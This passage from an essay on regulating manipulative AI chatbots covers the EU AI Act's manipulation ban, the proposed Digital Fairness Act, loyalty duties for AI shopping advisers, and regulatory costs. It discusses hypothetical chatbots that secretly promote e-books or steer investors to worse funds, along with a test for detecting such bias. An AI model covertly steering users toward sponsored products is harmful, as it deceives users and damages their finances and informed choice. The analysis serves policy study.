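| Condition | Chatbot that secretly promotes certain e-books | Chatbot that promotes the worse of two funds |
|---|---|---|
| It uses subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques | Probably, since it hides its intent | Possibly, since it can identify the better fund |
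| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing informed choice | Arguably, since few readers notice | Arguably, since many investors choose worse |
| The person makes a decision she would not otherwise have made | Yes, for many readers | Yes, for many investors |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Very unlikely for a $7 book | Not for a few pence, but possibly for a pension |

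The last condition, that the harm must be significant, excludes most everyday selling. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time. But a company that tricked ten million customers into wasting €2 each would gain €20 million without seriously harming any of them. The Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try to count the total loss, but it is unclear whether that would succeed. Harm is even harder to show when a chatbot misleads a voter, because she loses no money and may never regret her vote.

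The Act's threshold makes the rule better at protecting people's welfare than their autonomy. If a chatbot secretly steers a reader towards a book and she enjoys it, she has no complaint under the Act, although she does have one on Susser and colleagues' account.

The wording also leaves it unclear whether manipulation must be intentional. The Act covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so a distortion can count even if nobody intended it. But the technique must be subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and it is debatable whether this covers a furniture site whose software learns by trial and error that family pictures sell tables to lonely people. A second rule bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It too requires significant harm, and loneliness isn't clearly one of these vulnerabilities.

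### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid traders to design or run a website or app in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The ban would apply even without significant harm, so it could cover the e-book chatbot. The DSA has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and has large exceptions. The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs that would always be illegal, such as fake notifications and repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision.

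The rules on personal data are narrower. Traders could not use profiling to target adverts at people they are reasonably certain are children, or use sensitive data to target adverts at anyone. Personalised prices based on profiling would be illegal only if they were reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader was reasonably certain that the customer was a child or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. The Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban is missing from the article on advertising.

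Domínguez de Olazábal objects to the proposal's definition of vulnerability, because tiredness, debt or loneliness can make anyone easier to influence for a while. The definition includes a "specific misfortune or circumstance" only if it is grave enough to impair a person's judgement. A widow might qualify in the first weeks after her husband's death but not two years later, even if she is still lonely.

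The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations. But the European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal, which would apply only 12 months after becoming law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome much of the proposal but leave open whether it would protect people well enough when prices are personalised or AI agents shop for them.

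### Loyal advisers and separate adverts

Another approach is to give AI advisers a duty of loyalty, like the one that requires lawyers and doctors to put their clients' or patients' interests first. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding people's data should have similar duties, and Zac and Gal want lawmakers to consider them for AI shopping advisers.

A loyal adviser would set *w*, the weight on profit in the earlier formula for ranking desk lamps, to zero. The adviser could still recommend a £45 lamp to someone who sews in the evenings, but only because the lamp suited her.

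A regulator could check this with a test like the e-book experiment, telling the chatbot that a random fifth of the products were sponsored. Customers of a loyal adviser should choose a sponsored product about 20% of the time, compared with 61% for the openly persuasive chatbot. Reading the code would not always be enough, because a trained model may favour profitable products without containing an explicit *w*. Zac and Gal also found that a neutral LLM could detect manipulative wording in shopping conversations with moderate accuracy, so regulators might be able to automate part of the work.

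The main legal objection to making companies owe a duty of loyalty to their users comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen. They argued in 2019 that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that the two duties would conflict if the company earns its money from advertising. A rule could address this by separating recommendations from sponsorship, much as newspapers try to keep advertisers away from their reporters. OpenAI says it already keeps adverts from influencing ChatGPT's answers. A legal duty would let a regulator check this, and could forbid the company from training its model to increase advertising revenue.

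Britain banned commissions from investment providers to financial advisers at the end of 2012, so that advisers would not favour the products that paid them most. Clients then had to pay for advice directly, and regulators later worried that people with small savings were going without advice. A ban on sponsored recommendations could similarly lead AI companies to charge more or offer less to people who now use their assistants for free.

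Some personalised apps may already be close to falling under this kind of regulation. The AFM explains that a message about investments bought by similar customers can count as advice if it implies that those investments suit the recipient. The firm must then follow the rules on commissions and adviser competence.

### Costs, free speech and lost benefits

Safeguards can make companies abandon useful tools along with harmful ones. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York City employers stopped using hiring software, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the software, since recruiters have biases too. Worries about overregulation also contributed to Colorado's decision to repeal and replace its AI Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing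 and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

Weak rules also have costs. The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act would prevent consumer losses, including wasted time, of €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The actual figure would depend on how well regulators enforce the law.

In the United States, free speech protections are often the larger obstacle. Retailers argued that New York's required price notice violated the First Amendment by forcing them to make a misleading statement, but a federal judge dismissed the case. Courts tend to accept requirements to disclose plain facts more readily than limits on speech, so a rule requiring a campaign's chatbot to identify itself is easier to defend than a rule against its most persuasive arguments. Even a ban on false claims would be risky, because officials would have to decide which political claims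 were false, perhaps including claims about themselves.

Restricting personal data can also make services worse. When researchers limited Wayfair's recommendations to a week of browsing data, they estimated, using a model, that customers lost 19% of the benefit. The AFM cites a field experiment in which personalised alerts reduced overdraft fees for bank customers who were about to overdraw. If such alerts were off by default, the people who most needed them might never switch them on. Separate controls for each use would let a customer keep the overdraft warnings and refuse personalised promotions for loans.
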